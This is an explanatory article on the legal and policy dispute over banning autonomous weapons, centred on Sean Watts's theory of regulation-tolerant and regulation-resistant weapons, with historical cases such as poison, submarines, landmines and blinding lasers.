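# Sean Watts on Whether Autonomous Weapons Can Be Banned

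## What is the dispute over banning autonomous weapons, and who is Sean Watts?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2012 a coalition of non-governmental organisations has pressed governments to outlaw such weapons by treaty, and since 2014 governments have discussed the idea at the United Nations in Geneva. They have not agreed on a treaty. Some lawyers doubt that they need one, because the law of war, the international law that limits how armed conflict is fought, already binds the use of every weapon. (Lawyers also call it international humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict.)

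Sean Watts, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, asked what states were likely to accept, while most others in the dispute argued about what the law required or ought to require. To find out, he studied the history of older weapons such as poison, the crossbow, the submarine and the landmine. In 2016 he concluded that a ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely in the near future.

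### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most common definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense, according to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*. The department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, covers any weapon that after activation can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", where "engage" means attack. Human Rights Watch (2023), the advocacy organisation that has done most to make the case for a ban, noted that the 2023 revision kept this wording but dropped "human" before "operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can attack without further input from the operator. It depends on the operator's role rather than the machine's sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so even a crude weapon can meet it.

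Human Rights Watch had drawn the lines differently. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, a report of November 2012 written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons by what the human does:

- With a human *in the loop*, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a person's command.
- With a human *on the loop*, the weapon does both by itself while a person watches and can override it.
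- With a human *out of the loop*, the weapon does both with no human input at all.

Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", by which it meant all out-of-the-loop weapons and any on-the-loop weapons with too little supervision to make a practical difference. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons is broader for supervised weapons, because it includes any that can attack unprompted, however closely they are supervised.

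The Israeli Harpy, a cross between a drone and a cruise missile, is hard to classify. It flies by itself to a patrol area, searches for hostile radar signals, and destroys a target with an explosive warhead. Because no person picks out the individual radar, the Harpy seems to fit the US definition of an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch nevertheless listed it in 2012 among the "precursors" to fully autonomous weapons, reasoning that humans still controlled the decision to use lethal force. Both readings are defensible, because a person decides to send the Harpy against whatever radars are operating in an area but doesn't choose which one it hits. Engineering details can't settle whether "the decision to attack" is the choice to send the weapon or the selection of a particular radar.

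Older systems raise the same difficulty. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a gun that detects and fires on incoming missiles, in 1980, and describes it as capable of searching, tracking and attacking autonomously. Human Rights Watch called it "automatic" instead, because it carries out a programmed response in a fairly structured setting. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition covers mundane platforms that have existed for decades. This is a serious problem for anyone drafting a ban, because a treaty that used the US wording would outlaw equipment that the United States and its allies already rely on, while a much narrower one might forbid only weapons that nobody has built.

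Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and the American one may change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, discusses a White House memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. US policy does not forbid autonomous weapons, and the directive does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, set out to correct the belief that US policy bans these weapons.

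### The demand for a ban, and where states took it up

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition behind the demand, formed in October 2012 and launched publicly the next year, with Human Rights Watch among its founders. It asked for a preemptive ban, meaning a treaty that prohibits a weapon before states have widely fielded it. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2015), the Campaign's coordinator, called on states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. She added that requiring "meaningful human control" over attacks, a phrase many governments preferred, would amount to the same thing. One argument for acting early, which Human Rights Watch had made in 2012, was that states grow more reluctant to give up a weapon the further its development has gone.

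The Campaign has since changed its demands. In Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies*, the coalition proposes a treaty that would prohibit weapons that do not allow meaningful human control and all autonomous weapons that target people, and would regulate other autonomous weapons. This demand is more modest in form, though a ban on every system that targets people would still be broad.

Governments began to take public positions in 2013. Wareham counted 44 that spoke on the subject for the first time that year, and a UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium. In May 2014 the discussion moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties held an informal meeting of experts that 87 states attended. A second meeting followed in April 2015, shortly before Watts published the first of his two articles.

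The CCW is a framework for adopting protocols, each of which deals with a particular kind of weapon or hazard; the convention itself bans no weapon. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. In 2015 the Campaign hoped for a sixth. As Wareham described the process, a formal Group of Governmental Experts would replace the informal talks, the parties would then adopt a mandate to negotiate, and negotiators would produce a Protocol VI. Each state would still have to decide for itself whether to accept the result.

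The parties make these decisions by consensus, including the decision to keep talking, so one government can hold up all the others. The CCW had 121 parties in 2015 and now has 128, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). When the parties met in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

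States do not have to use the CCW. Hollis (2016), in *Setting the Stage*, observed that campaigners favoured a separate treaty conference, presumably because one had produced the landmine convention, while some governments might prefer to hold no conference and interpret existing law for themselves. A separate conference can go ahead without unwilling states, but its treaty does not bind them.

### General principles, specific rules and weapons reviews

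"Existing law" means two different things here, and Watts organises his work around the distinction. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts 2015) starts from it. General principles bind the use of every weapon. One forbids unnecessary suffering, another (discrimination) requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians, and a third (honour) forbids treachery. Watts calls the principles a "form of standing consent", meaning that states have already agreed to them, so they apply to a new weapon from the day it appears. The International Court of Justice took the same view in 1996, when it noted that the newness of nuclear weapons was no argument against applying the law of war to them.

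A specific rule bans or limits one named kind of weapon, and states have to agree to it separately. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 set such a rule when it banned small explosive projectiles. It also condemned arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", an early statement of the principle against unnecessary suffering.

Principles apply to every weapon, but they are vague. Watts gives an example from the history of the principle against unnecessary suffering. A declaration drafted at Brussels in 1874 prohibited weapons "calculated to cause" such suffering, which suggests that the designer must have intended it. The English version of the 1899 Hague Regulations, which descended directly from the Brussels text, prohibited weapons "of a nature to cause" it, and nobody explained the change. The first wording suggests that a weapon that inflicts needless injury by accident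 does not break the rule, while the second could be read to prohibit it. Almost every state accepted the principle, but lawyers could still disagree about what it prohibited. Watts concludes that the principles have done little to restrain states from adopting new weapons and are a poor guide to which weapons the law will restrict next.

States apply the principles to new weapons mainly through weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited". The reviewing lawyers check the weapon against specific rules and against the general principles. They also determine whether it is unlawful in itself, meaning that nobody could lawfully use it in any circumstances. A weapon that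 nobody can aim at a military target would be unlawful in itself, but a rifle is not, even though a soldier can commit a crime with one.

The weak point of weapons reviews is that each state reviews its own weapons. The United States is not a party to the protocol but conducts reviews anyway. Human Rights Watch cites a report that US military lawyers saw no need to review the Predator drone when the Air Force armed it with Hellfire missiles, because the drone and the missile had each passed separately. At the CCW meeting in April 2015, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States all recommended weapons reviews as a way to assess autonomous weapons. The Campaign replied that reviews alone were "not nearly enough".

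### Watts and his two articles

Watts served for fifteen years as an active-duty US Army officer, in a tank battalion and as a military lawyer, and for ten years in the Army Reserve, where his postings included US Cyber Command. According to the Lieber Institute's *Prof Sean Watts*, he also held a chair in constitutional law at Creighton University in Nebraska and worked on a defence team at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. From 2010 to 2016 he helped draft both volumes of the *Tallinn Manual*, in which a group of experts set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. He now co-directs the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the study of law and warfare. Texas Tech University's *Sean Watts*, a 2025 biography, adds that he co-directs the drafting of a similar manual on artificial intelligence in war.

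His 2015 article appeared in *International Law Studies*, a journal of the US Naval War College, while he was at Creighton. Watts complained that nobody had explained why some attempts to regulate weapons succeed easily while others, aimed at apparently similar technologies, fail. The article is a long historical survey of thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear arms, with no separate section on autonomous weapons. It ends with a theory that much of the explanation lies in the weapons themselves. Some are regulation-tolerant, meaning they have traits that make states likely to accept specific legal limits on them. Others are regulation-resistant, and states tend to refuse the limits or ignore them. He named six traits, including effectiveness and novelty.

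Watts credits the idea for his theory to a presentation by Eric Jensen, another law professor, at a workshop on future weapons that the Naval War College and the International Committee of the Red Cross held in February 2015. Wareham's report lists the same workshop among those that campaigners attended. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch was there, as was the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons. Watts also thanks Bonnie Docherty and Michael Schmitt, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, for comments on his drafts. Docherty wrote *Losing Humanity*, which argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the law of war, and Schmitt published a reply to it in 2013. Their help does not mean that either of them endorsed the theory.

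The second article, *Autonomous Weapons: Regulation Tolerant or Regulation Resistant?*, appeared in 2016 in the *Temple International and Comparative Law Journal*. It almost certainly grew out of a one-day workshop that Temple University's law school and the Red Cross committee had held the previous autumn. Temple Law's *Autonomous Legal Reasoning* (2016) announced that the journal would publish short think-pieces written for the workshop, and Hollis, who hosted it, refers readers to Watts's article as part of the resulting volume. The article's scope fits that origin, since it takes the 2015 model as given and applies it to one more weapon. Watts found that autonomous weapons have traits of both regulation-tolerant and regulation-resistant weapons, but more of the resistant kind. He thought a preemptive ban, or a specific treaty with meaningful ratification, was unlikely "in the immediate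 future".

### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who oppose or doubt a ban tend to make several claims at once. For example, a 2013 paper by the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman is subtitled *Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can*. But the claims that existing law applies, that a ban is unwise and that a ban is unlikely each need different evidence.

The two sides dispute whether existing law is enough, but they largely agree that it applies to autonomous weapons. Hollis quotes a Red Cross expert meeting that had "no doubt" of this. Human Rights Watch relies on it too, because accusing the weapons of breaking existing rules assumes that those rules apply to them.

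Casey-Maslen (2021), in *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, made both of the other claims, calling a ban "premature" and "destined to fail". Casey-Maslen thought it premature because nobody yet knew whether such weapons would protect civilians better or worse than the alternatives, which is a reason to think a ban unwise. The prediction that it would fail rested on most major military powers being set on fielding the weapons, which is a reason to think a ban unlikely. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. For example, a campaigner who thinks a ban wise but unlikely has a reason to look for a forum where Russia has no veto. A general who opposes a ban but expects one has a reason to send good lawyers to the talks in Geneva.

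Watts concluded in 2016 that a ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely. This is a forecast of how states will behave, so it could be correct even if the weapons proved as bad for civilians as Human Rights Watch feared.

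## Does the existing law of war already govern autonomous weapons?

The existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons, and hardly anyone in the dispute denies it. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher wrote of a "universal consensus" on the point, and added that the duty to review new weapons would be absurd if the law did not apply to them. At the time, Schmitt headed the international law department at the US Naval War College, where Thurnher, an army lawyer, also taught. The disagreement is about what the law allows an autonomous weapon to do, and whether general principles restrain such weapons well enough without a specific rule.

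### The argument of *Losing Humanity*

Human Rights Watch based its 2012 case for a ban mainly on the legal premise that fully autonomous weapons could not obey the rules that protect civilians. The first obstacle was the principle of discrimination. In the wars that the United States and Israel had been fighting, enemy fighters often wore no uniform, and soldiers had to recognise them by their conduct. Human Rights Watch argued that better sensors would not solve this, because recognising an enemy often means judging what a person intends. Its example was a mother who sees her two children playing with toy guns close to a soldier and runs over in fear, shouting at them to stop. A person could recognise that she was afraid and that the children were playing, but a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it.

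The principle of proportionality raises a harder problem. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula converts one into the other, so courts ask what a reasonable person in the attacker's position would have expected. Human Rights Watch imagined an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. Cars come and go, a school bus may appear, and the value of killing the leader depends on who he is and how the war is going. The group argued that no programmer could foresee every such situation and that software could not reproduce the judgment involved.

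Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had proposed a remedy he called an "ethical governor", which would make a weapon run two checks before firing. The weapon would first establish whether the law or its rules of engagement prohibited the attack, and whether its orders required it. It would then estimate the military effect and the damage to civilians, and an algorithm would compare the two. Arkin thought such a weapon might behave better than soldiers because it would feel no fear or anger and would not need to protect itself. Human Rights Watch accepted that emotions can lead soldiers to kill civilians but answered that compassion also stops them. A soldier who could lawfully shoot a child pointing a gun may still hold fire, and troops may refuse an order to fire on their own people.

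The last premise was that nobody would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. A commander might have been unable to foresee what the weapon did, and the programmer would not have intended it. Manufacturers seldom face punishment for how armies use their products, and poor or displaced victims are unlikely to sue a foreign company. Punishing the machine would satisfy no one. Human Rights Watch concluded that states should ban the weapons in advance.

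Schmitt (2013) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that if autonomous weapons could not meet the legal standards, customary law (unwritten law that binds states generally) would already forbid them, even without a treaty. So a campaigner who argues for a treaty on the ground that these weapons cannot meet the standards still has to explain what the treaty would add.

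### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Schmitt's main objection was that Human Rights Watch had confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether someone has used it unlawfully. Biological weapons, for example, are unlawful in themselves, even when an army uses them only against enemy soldiers.

A weapon can be unlawful in itself on three general grounds: it causes unnecessary suffering, it cannot be directed at a specific military target, or its effects spread beyond anyone's control, as a disease does. Schmitt argued that autonomy alone meets none of these tests. Whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, for instance, depends on what its munition does to the body, not on how it chose the target. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, agreed on all three grounds. They accepted that an autonomous weapon's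 decisions might be unpredictable, but the third ground concerns a weapon's effects, which can be predictable even when its decisions are not, as when it drops a bomb with a known blast.

The second ground is the contentious one. Schmitt argued that even a weapon with no ability to tell a civilian from a soldier could be lawful, because some battlefields contain no civilians. He cited as precedent the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Scuds were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city reliably, so firing them at cities was unlawful. But Iraq could have fired them at troops in open desert, so he reasoned that they were not unlawful in themselves.

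This precedent is weaker than it looks because, as Watts notes, the British and Canadian military manuals both cite the Scud as an example of a weapon that is indiscriminate in itself. Schmitt excluded the missile from that category, but government lawyers in two countries allied to the United States included it. Experts had been arguing about the category since the early 1970s, when some denied that any weapon could be indiscriminate by nature. Additional Protocol I settled in 1977 that a weapon could be, but experts could still disagree about which ones were.

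### The same weapon in the desert and in a town

One of Schmitt's examples of a lawful use is an attack on a tank formation in a remote desert. Suppose an army builds an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for large tracked vehicles and bombs them, but cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer.

The army's lawyers first conduct a weapons review, which judges the aircraft largely by what the army says it is for. An aircraft meant for desert warfare can pass as long as its range or programming keeps it away from civilians. Schmitt accepts that a weapon meant for places where civilians and fighters mix must be able to tell them apart, so the same aircraft with the same software is unlawful in itself if the army wants it for fighting in towns.

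If a commander sends the aircraft against a tank column in empty desert, every vehicle it can find is a lawful target, and there is no civilian harm to weigh. The attack can be lawful even though the aircraft makes none of the judgments Human Rights Watch thought a machine couldn't make, because the commander made them before launch. The commander must still take feasible precautions, such as sending a surveillance drone first if it could confirm what is in the area and the army can spare one.

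The surviving tanks retreat into a town, and the commander sends the aircraft after them. The aircraft may bomb a bulldozer with its driver inside. According to Schmitt, the commander has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack by using a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters where the two mix.

This result would change if better sensors let the aircraft recognise tanks, but it would still need a threshold of doubt above which it would not fire. Schmitt admitted that this would be hard to program, since the legal test is how much doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. For proportionality, he suggested that people set a conservative limit in advance, such as a maximum level of civilian harm for destroying one tank. The software could raise the limit if it found a concentration of tanks, or adjust it according to whether a tank was heading towards the front.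 He doubted that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage robustly by themselves. The army would also have to use a piloted aircraft instead if it could destroy the tank with less harm to civilians, an equal chance of success and no significant danger to the pilot.

In a town, where a great deal can change between launch and strike, the hard question is when someone has to make the proportionality judgment. Replying to its critics in 2016, Human Rights Watch insisted that the judgment belongs to the moment of attack. A commander who decides at launch is relying on a programmer's prediction of how the weapon will behave later, and by then a tank that stood alone may have a school bus beside it. Anderson and colleagues put more weight on planning. They observed that commanders already take most precautions before an attack begins, and that the soldiers who carry it out often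 know too little about the whole operation to revise them. The disagreement hardly matters in an empty desert, where little is likely to change before the strike. Anderson and colleagues themselves called it an open question whether anyone could build a system able to judge proportionality in a town.

Human Rights Watch's second reply to the desert example was that armies would not keep the weapons in the desert. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, had also described lawful attacks on isolated targets in unpopulated desert. Armed forces later used these munitions widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This history is good evidence that a rule that depends on commanders choosing the right place will sometimes fail, and it is a better argument for a treaty than the claim that no lawful use exists. It does not refute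 Schmitt, though, because frequent misuse does not make a weapon unlawful in itself.

### Who answers for a mistake

Schmitt thought the worry about accountability rested on a false premise, because people remain responsible for a weapon even when nobody controls a particular shot. A person who programs it to commit war crimes is liable, as are an operator who launches it where it cannot distinguish its targets and a superior who knew or should have known and did nothing.

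The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Human Rights Watch accepted in 2012 that a commander who recklessly deployed such a weapon could be liable. The hard case is a weapon that is built and used with care but kills civilians in a way nobody foresaw. Command responsibility fits this case poorly, as Human Rights Watch explained in 2016, because it punishes superiors for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, and a machine cannot commit a crime because it has no intent. Civil claims face other barriers. In the United States, the government is presumptively immune from suit, and so are its contractors if they built the weapon to the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead it.

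An ordinary missile that loses its guidance can also kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime. The objection is therefore strongest if autonomy makes such deaths more common or harder to explain. Anderson and colleagues conceded that people may be unable, even afterwards, to work out why a complex system acted as it did. They did not think this put the weapons beyond existing law, because operators can know a system's general limits without understanding its internal workings, as they already do with much military equipment.

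### Adapting existing law or adding to it

Anderson and colleagues opposed a ban largely for practical reasons. A highly automated weapon and a fully autonomous one are basically the same machine. If a weapon lets a human veto its attacks, its owner can probably reprogram it to remove the veto, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. They expected a ban to be easy to evade and to favor states that refused to join or cheated.

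They proposed rules at three levels instead:

- States would eventually agree on an international instrument. It would confirm that existing law governs autonomous weapons, and it might say what a commander must know before using one, or require a means of shutting it down.
- Each government would adopt its own rules and publish its general policies.
- Weapon makers and armed forces would work out tests and operating procedures.

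They wanted informal discussion among states to come first, because formal treaty negotiations that start too early tend to lock governments into rigid positions.

The opponents of a ban who proposed this plan thought existing law was the right framework, but that it would probably need an international instrument to make it more precise. Schmitt was more confident in existing law, and called its restrictions on use "sufficiently robust to safeguard humanitarian values". He also warned that a ban might deprive commanders of weapons that would harm fewer civilians than human-operated ones.

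Human Rights Watch argued that a treaty would add to the existing law of war, and its argument holds even if some autonomous weapons could obey that law. The law deals mainly with how armies use weapons, whereas a treaty could stop states from developing and producing them. It would also spare each government from having to reach its own conclusion in a weapons review. Fewer than 30 states were known to have a review process in 2016, no international body monitored the results, and Human Rights Watch knew of no state that had stopped developing or producing a weapon because it failed a review. The lack of known cases is suggestive but not conclusive, because states do not have to publish their reviews and might never disclose that they rejected a weapon.

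The two sides also disagreed about the Martens Clause, which first appeared in a Hague convention of 1899. It provides that in cases that treaties do not cover, people are still protected by principles that include humanity and the "public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued that the clause applies to autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them. As evidence of the public conscience, it cited a 2015 survey in which 56 per cent of 1,002 people from 54 countries opposed the weapons. Schmitt replied that the clause only fills gaps in the law, and that modern treaties and custom have left few.

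Watts found that lawyers read the clause in at least four ways. Some treat it as a legal standard in its own right, and others as a reference to rules found elsewhere, a guide to interpreting those rules, or a political statement with no legal force. He thought the readings that give it no independent force probably prevail. Under those readings, an opinion poll showing public opposition to a weapon would not make it unlawful.

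### Where Watts stands

Watts agreed with Schmitt that the general principles bind every new weapon without states having to consent again, but he was much less impressed by what the principles achieve. His fullest example is the principle against unnecessary suffering, whose English text changed without explanation from "calculated to cause" to "of a nature to cause".

The wording kept changing. The English translation of the 1907 Hague Regulations went back to "calculated to cause", although the official French had not changed. Additional Protocol I used "of a nature to cause" in 1977. The statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal used "calculated to cause" again in 1993, and a few years later the statute of the International Criminal Court returned to "of a nature to cause". States made that last provision enforceable only for weapons that they had banned comprehensively and listed in an annex,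 which they had not produced when Watts wrote in 2015.

In 1997 the International Committee of the Red Cross tried to use medical evidence, rather than arguments about wording, to decide which weapons cause unnecessary suffering. A weapon would qualify if it met any one of four criteria, one of which was a death rate above 25 per cent in the field or 5 per cent in hospital. States objected to the data because it came from Red Cross hospitals, where most patients were civilians, who had not received the first aid that armies give their own wounded. The committee had abandoned the project by 2001.

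This history is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, because Schmitt was right that autonomy has little to do with how much a wound hurts. The disagreement over the Scud is more relevant, since it concerns the principle that would apply to an undiscriminating machine. The rules that decide the tank example also depend on imprecise words such as "feasible", "excessive" and "reasonable", and in practice each state usually applies them to itself. Watts concluded that, except in the most obvious cases, it is exceptionally difficult to predict whether states will agree that a weapon violates a principle. If so, Schmitt could be right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons but too confident that it is sufficient.

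Watts's argument is of only limited help to campaigners, however. He thought that states like vague principles because these leave them free to decide for themselves, which is a reason to expect them to resist a specific rule. He also allowed that states might reject a ban on a weapon but accept limits on its use through interpretation of the existing principles. This is close to what Anderson and colleagues proposed.

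Anderson and colleagues suggested the *Tallinn Manual* on cyber operations as a model for such an interpretation, though with more direct involvement and endorsement by states. The *Tallinn Manual*, like the manual on artificial intelligence that Watts now co-directs, sets out how its authors read existing law. Such a manual cannot create a ban because its authors cannot bind states, but where the authors agree, it can clarify a vague rule.

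A manual may not help much where lawyers disagree. Lawyers disputed, for example, whether customary law requires an attacker who is unsure about a normally civilian object, such as a house, to presume that the enemy is not using it for military purposes. The *Tallinn Manual* experts settled on allowing an attacker to strike such an object only "following a careful assessment". Schmitt, who edited the manual, called this position "admittedly tautological".

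## Why have states accepted limits on some weapons and refused them on others?

States have mostly accepted limits on weapons they could fight without and refused limits on weapons that did something no other weapon could. This is the main idea of Watts's 2015 article, although he thinks usefulness is only one of six traits that make a weapon regulation-tolerant or regulation-resistant.

Watts still calls the general principles the "primary indicators" of whether a rule will succeed. This seems to conflict with his complaint that they are too vague to predict much, but both can be true if the principles settle only the obvious cases. For example, states agreed to ban the use of fragments that X-rays cannot detect, which plainly cause needless suffering; diseases, which nobody can aim; and poison, which most societies have regarded as treacherous. For weapons whose legal status is less obvious,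 Watts looks at the weapon's own traits.

### The six traits

Watts thinks effectiveness may be the most important trait, and he divides it into access and dominance. A weapon gives access if it reaches enemies who used to be out of reach. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons can send fire round corners into bunkers and caves, and states have kept them despite long campaigns against the burns they cause. The CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiaries restricts attacks near concentrations of civilians but gives enemy soldiers no protection. Aircraft offered even more access. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years. By the time a second conference renewed the ban in 1907, the aeroplane had arrived. France, Germany, Japan and Russia had all joined the 1899 ban but did not ratify the renewal. Lawmakers gradually stopped trying to restrict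 aircraft and focused instead on what they could bomb.

A weapon gives dominance if it can win a war. Watts's example is nuclear weapons. When he wrote, only the general principles restrained their use in war, and he expected states to resist regulation of any new weapon of comparable power just as strongly. In 2017 states without nuclear weapons adopted a treaty that bans them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Watts uses gas as the opposite case. Armies fired as many as 66 million gas shells in the First World War without gaining a decisive advantage, and he thinks this helps explain why states soon agreed to ban its use.

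States have treated new weapons inconsistently. They accepted early limits on aerial bombing and on chemical and biological weapons, but resisted them on submarines, nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. Watts borrows a partial explanation from Robert O'Connell, a historian of weapons, who argued that soldiers readily accept a weapon with a recognisable ancestor, as the missile has in the catapult shot, and distrust one without. This might explain why officers at the early peace conferences were willing to restrict gas, but not why states resisted limits on nuclear weapons, which also had no ancestor.

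Deployment means how far armed forces have bought a weapon and built it into their operations. States are somewhat readier to give up weapons they have not deployed. They seldom agree to ban widely deployed ones, though they sometimes accept limits on their use. Armies laid hundreds of millions of landmines in the Second World War, and in 1980 the states negotiating the CCW could not agree on a ban, so they adopted rules about where to lay mines and how to record them. A separate treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and had 162 parties by 2015, but these did not include China, Russia or the United States. Similarly, after a proposal for a CCW protocol on cluster munitions failed in 2006, Norway began negotiations outside the CCW that led to a ban in 2008, which those three states have not joined either.

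Watts himself calls the link between a weapon's deployment and states' tolerance of it "tenuous", because states tend not to build plainly unlawful weapons. A weapon's bad reputation may therefore explain both why nobody fielded it and why states agreed to ban it.

His next trait is medical compatibility, or whether military doctors can treat the wounds a weapon causes. Surgeons use X-rays to find fragments in a body, and if the fragments don't show up, they have to cut the patient open to look. The CCW's protocol against weapons that injure with undetectable fragments is one sentence long, and the records of the negotiations show no serious disagreement. By contrast, field hospitals routinely treat wounds from ordinary bullets and shell fragments, and states have rarely agreed to restrict those weapons. Watts claims "impressive predictive value" for this trait, but in the next sentence he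 describes weapons with hard-to-treat wounds as only "marginally more tolerant of regulation". The weaker claim fits his evidence better. Burns are hard to treat, yet states did not agree to ban incendiaries, and undetectable fragments were easy to give up partly because they offered little military advantage.

A disruptive weapon threatens an established military or social order. The powers that benefit from that order try to outlaw the weapon and nearly always fail, so Watts treats disruptiveness as an especially strong sign that a weapon will be hard to regulate. By the eleventh century, a crossbow bolt could pierce the armour of the best-equipped knight, and crossbowmen needed little training. Historians commonly report that a church council banned the crossbow in 1139, but Watts mentions a commentary that reads the text as a ban on betting at archery tournaments, and says he cannot judge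 which reading is right. Crossbows spread regardless, and some cities later made owning one a condition of citizenship.

Poison doesn't fit this pattern. It let weak people kill powerful ones, yet bans on it are ancient and almost universal. Watts suggests that poison disrupted politics, through assassination, more than battle. This explanation narrows the theory after the fact to fit poison, and it doesn't account for chemical weapons, which states banned even though he describes them as able to "hamstring the most efficient and powerful armed forces".

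The last trait is notoriety, or public revulsion, which campaigners can raise, unlike the other traits. Landmines were useful and widely deployed, which would both suggest that states would resist limits on them. But a coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in 1992 to campaign against them, and five years later states adopted the treaty it sought.

### Submarines and blinding lasers

Submarines allowed a weaker navy to attack ships that a stronger surface fleet would otherwise have protected. Britain, which had the strongest fleet, failed to get a ban in 1899 and again after the First World War. At a naval conference in Washington in 1922, the American delegation received about 400,000 letters and telegrams in favour of restraints on submarines and 4,000 against. The delegates agreed to a treaty under which a submarine could not destroy a merchant ship without first moving everyone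 on board to safety. A submarine that could not follow the rules had to let the ship go. The treaty never took effect, but states repeated the rule in 1930 and 1936. According to Watts, no major naval power followed it in the Second World War.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, then at Yale, agrees that the rule failed, except in the case of Japan. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, adds a practical reason, which is that a submarine could hardly obey the rule and remain useful because it depends on stealth and has no room for another ship's crew.

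States also rejected a ban on blinding lasers at first. Sweden proposed one during the negotiations for the CCW, but other states opposed it, partly because they feared losing the lasers that measure range and mark targets. In the decade before 1995 governments still dismissed the weapons as "science fiction", according to a post published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2019). By early 1995 manufacturers were advertising two laser weapons capable of blinding people. The United States dropped its opposition to a ban that year, and the CCW's parties adopted one in October. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies may still use lasers to aim or to dazzle people temporarily. Crootof found no recorded violation of the ban and thought it might be the most successful weapons ban ever.

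Watts did not score these weapons trait by trait, but his histories and Crootof's supply most of what is needed to do so.

| Trait | Submarines | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Resistant: they reached ships that a surface fleet protected | Tolerant: they reached nothing that other direct-fire weapons could not |
| Novelty | Resistant: early attempts at a ban failed | Resistant: states rejected Sweden's proposal |
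| Deployment | Resistant by the Second World War, when navies had many | Tolerant: nobody had fielded one |
| Medical compatibility | Weakly resistant: they used much the same guns and torpedoes as surface ships | Tolerant: no treatment restores the victim's sight |
| Disruptiveness | Resistant: they threatened British naval supremacy | Tolerant: they threatened no established order |
| Notoriety | Tolerant: the public letters ran a hundred to one for restraint | Tolerant: campaigners showed photographs of soldiers blinded by gas |

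Five traits suggest that submarines would resist limits, and five suggest that blinding lasers would tolerate them. Both match what happened, but Watts drew the traits from these same histories, so the match is not an independent test. Watts does not say whether novelty makes a weapon easier or harder to limit, so the entries for that trait only record what happened.

Watts lists blinding lasers as resisting regulation because they were new and as accepting it because they had not been deployed. Both classifications fit the history, since states rejected a ban in the 1970s and adopted one in 1995. But a new weapon is usually also undeployed, so the two traits can lead to opposite forecasts from the same fact. The history of the lasers suggests a way to reconcile the traits. States would not ban the weapon while they doubted that anyone could build it, and might not have banned it once their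 armies relied on it. If there was a period in between when a ban was possible, Watts's traits do not show when such a period begins or how long it lasts.

### Weak points in the theory

Watts concedes that political, cultural and religious factors may matter more than anything about the weapon, as may timing and the personalities of negotiators. Chemical weapons are a good example. The Geneva protocol of 1925 banned only their use, and major powers reserved the right to ignore it if an enemy did. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned making and possessing them, and it set up an organisation with power to inspect. An essay from the Hoover Institution attributes the later law's greater strength to monitoring institutions and near-universal condemnation. Watts adds that the end of the Cold War made inspections possible. Gas was no less deadly in 1993 than in 1925, so its physical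 traits can't explain why the law became much stricter.

Watts also accepts that a weapon may have traits of both kinds, in which case the stronger set should prevail. But he doesn't say how much weight each trait carries, so nobody can tell in advance which set is stronger. Landmines and submarines were both effective and notorious, yet most states banned landmines, while attempts to ban submarines failed. Watts can explain each result by stressing a different trait, but only once he knows the result. The traits also overlap, so adding them up can count the same fact twice. Disruptive weapons are usually effective, for example, and Watts admits that medical compatibility is not entirely distinct from the principle against unnecessary suffering.

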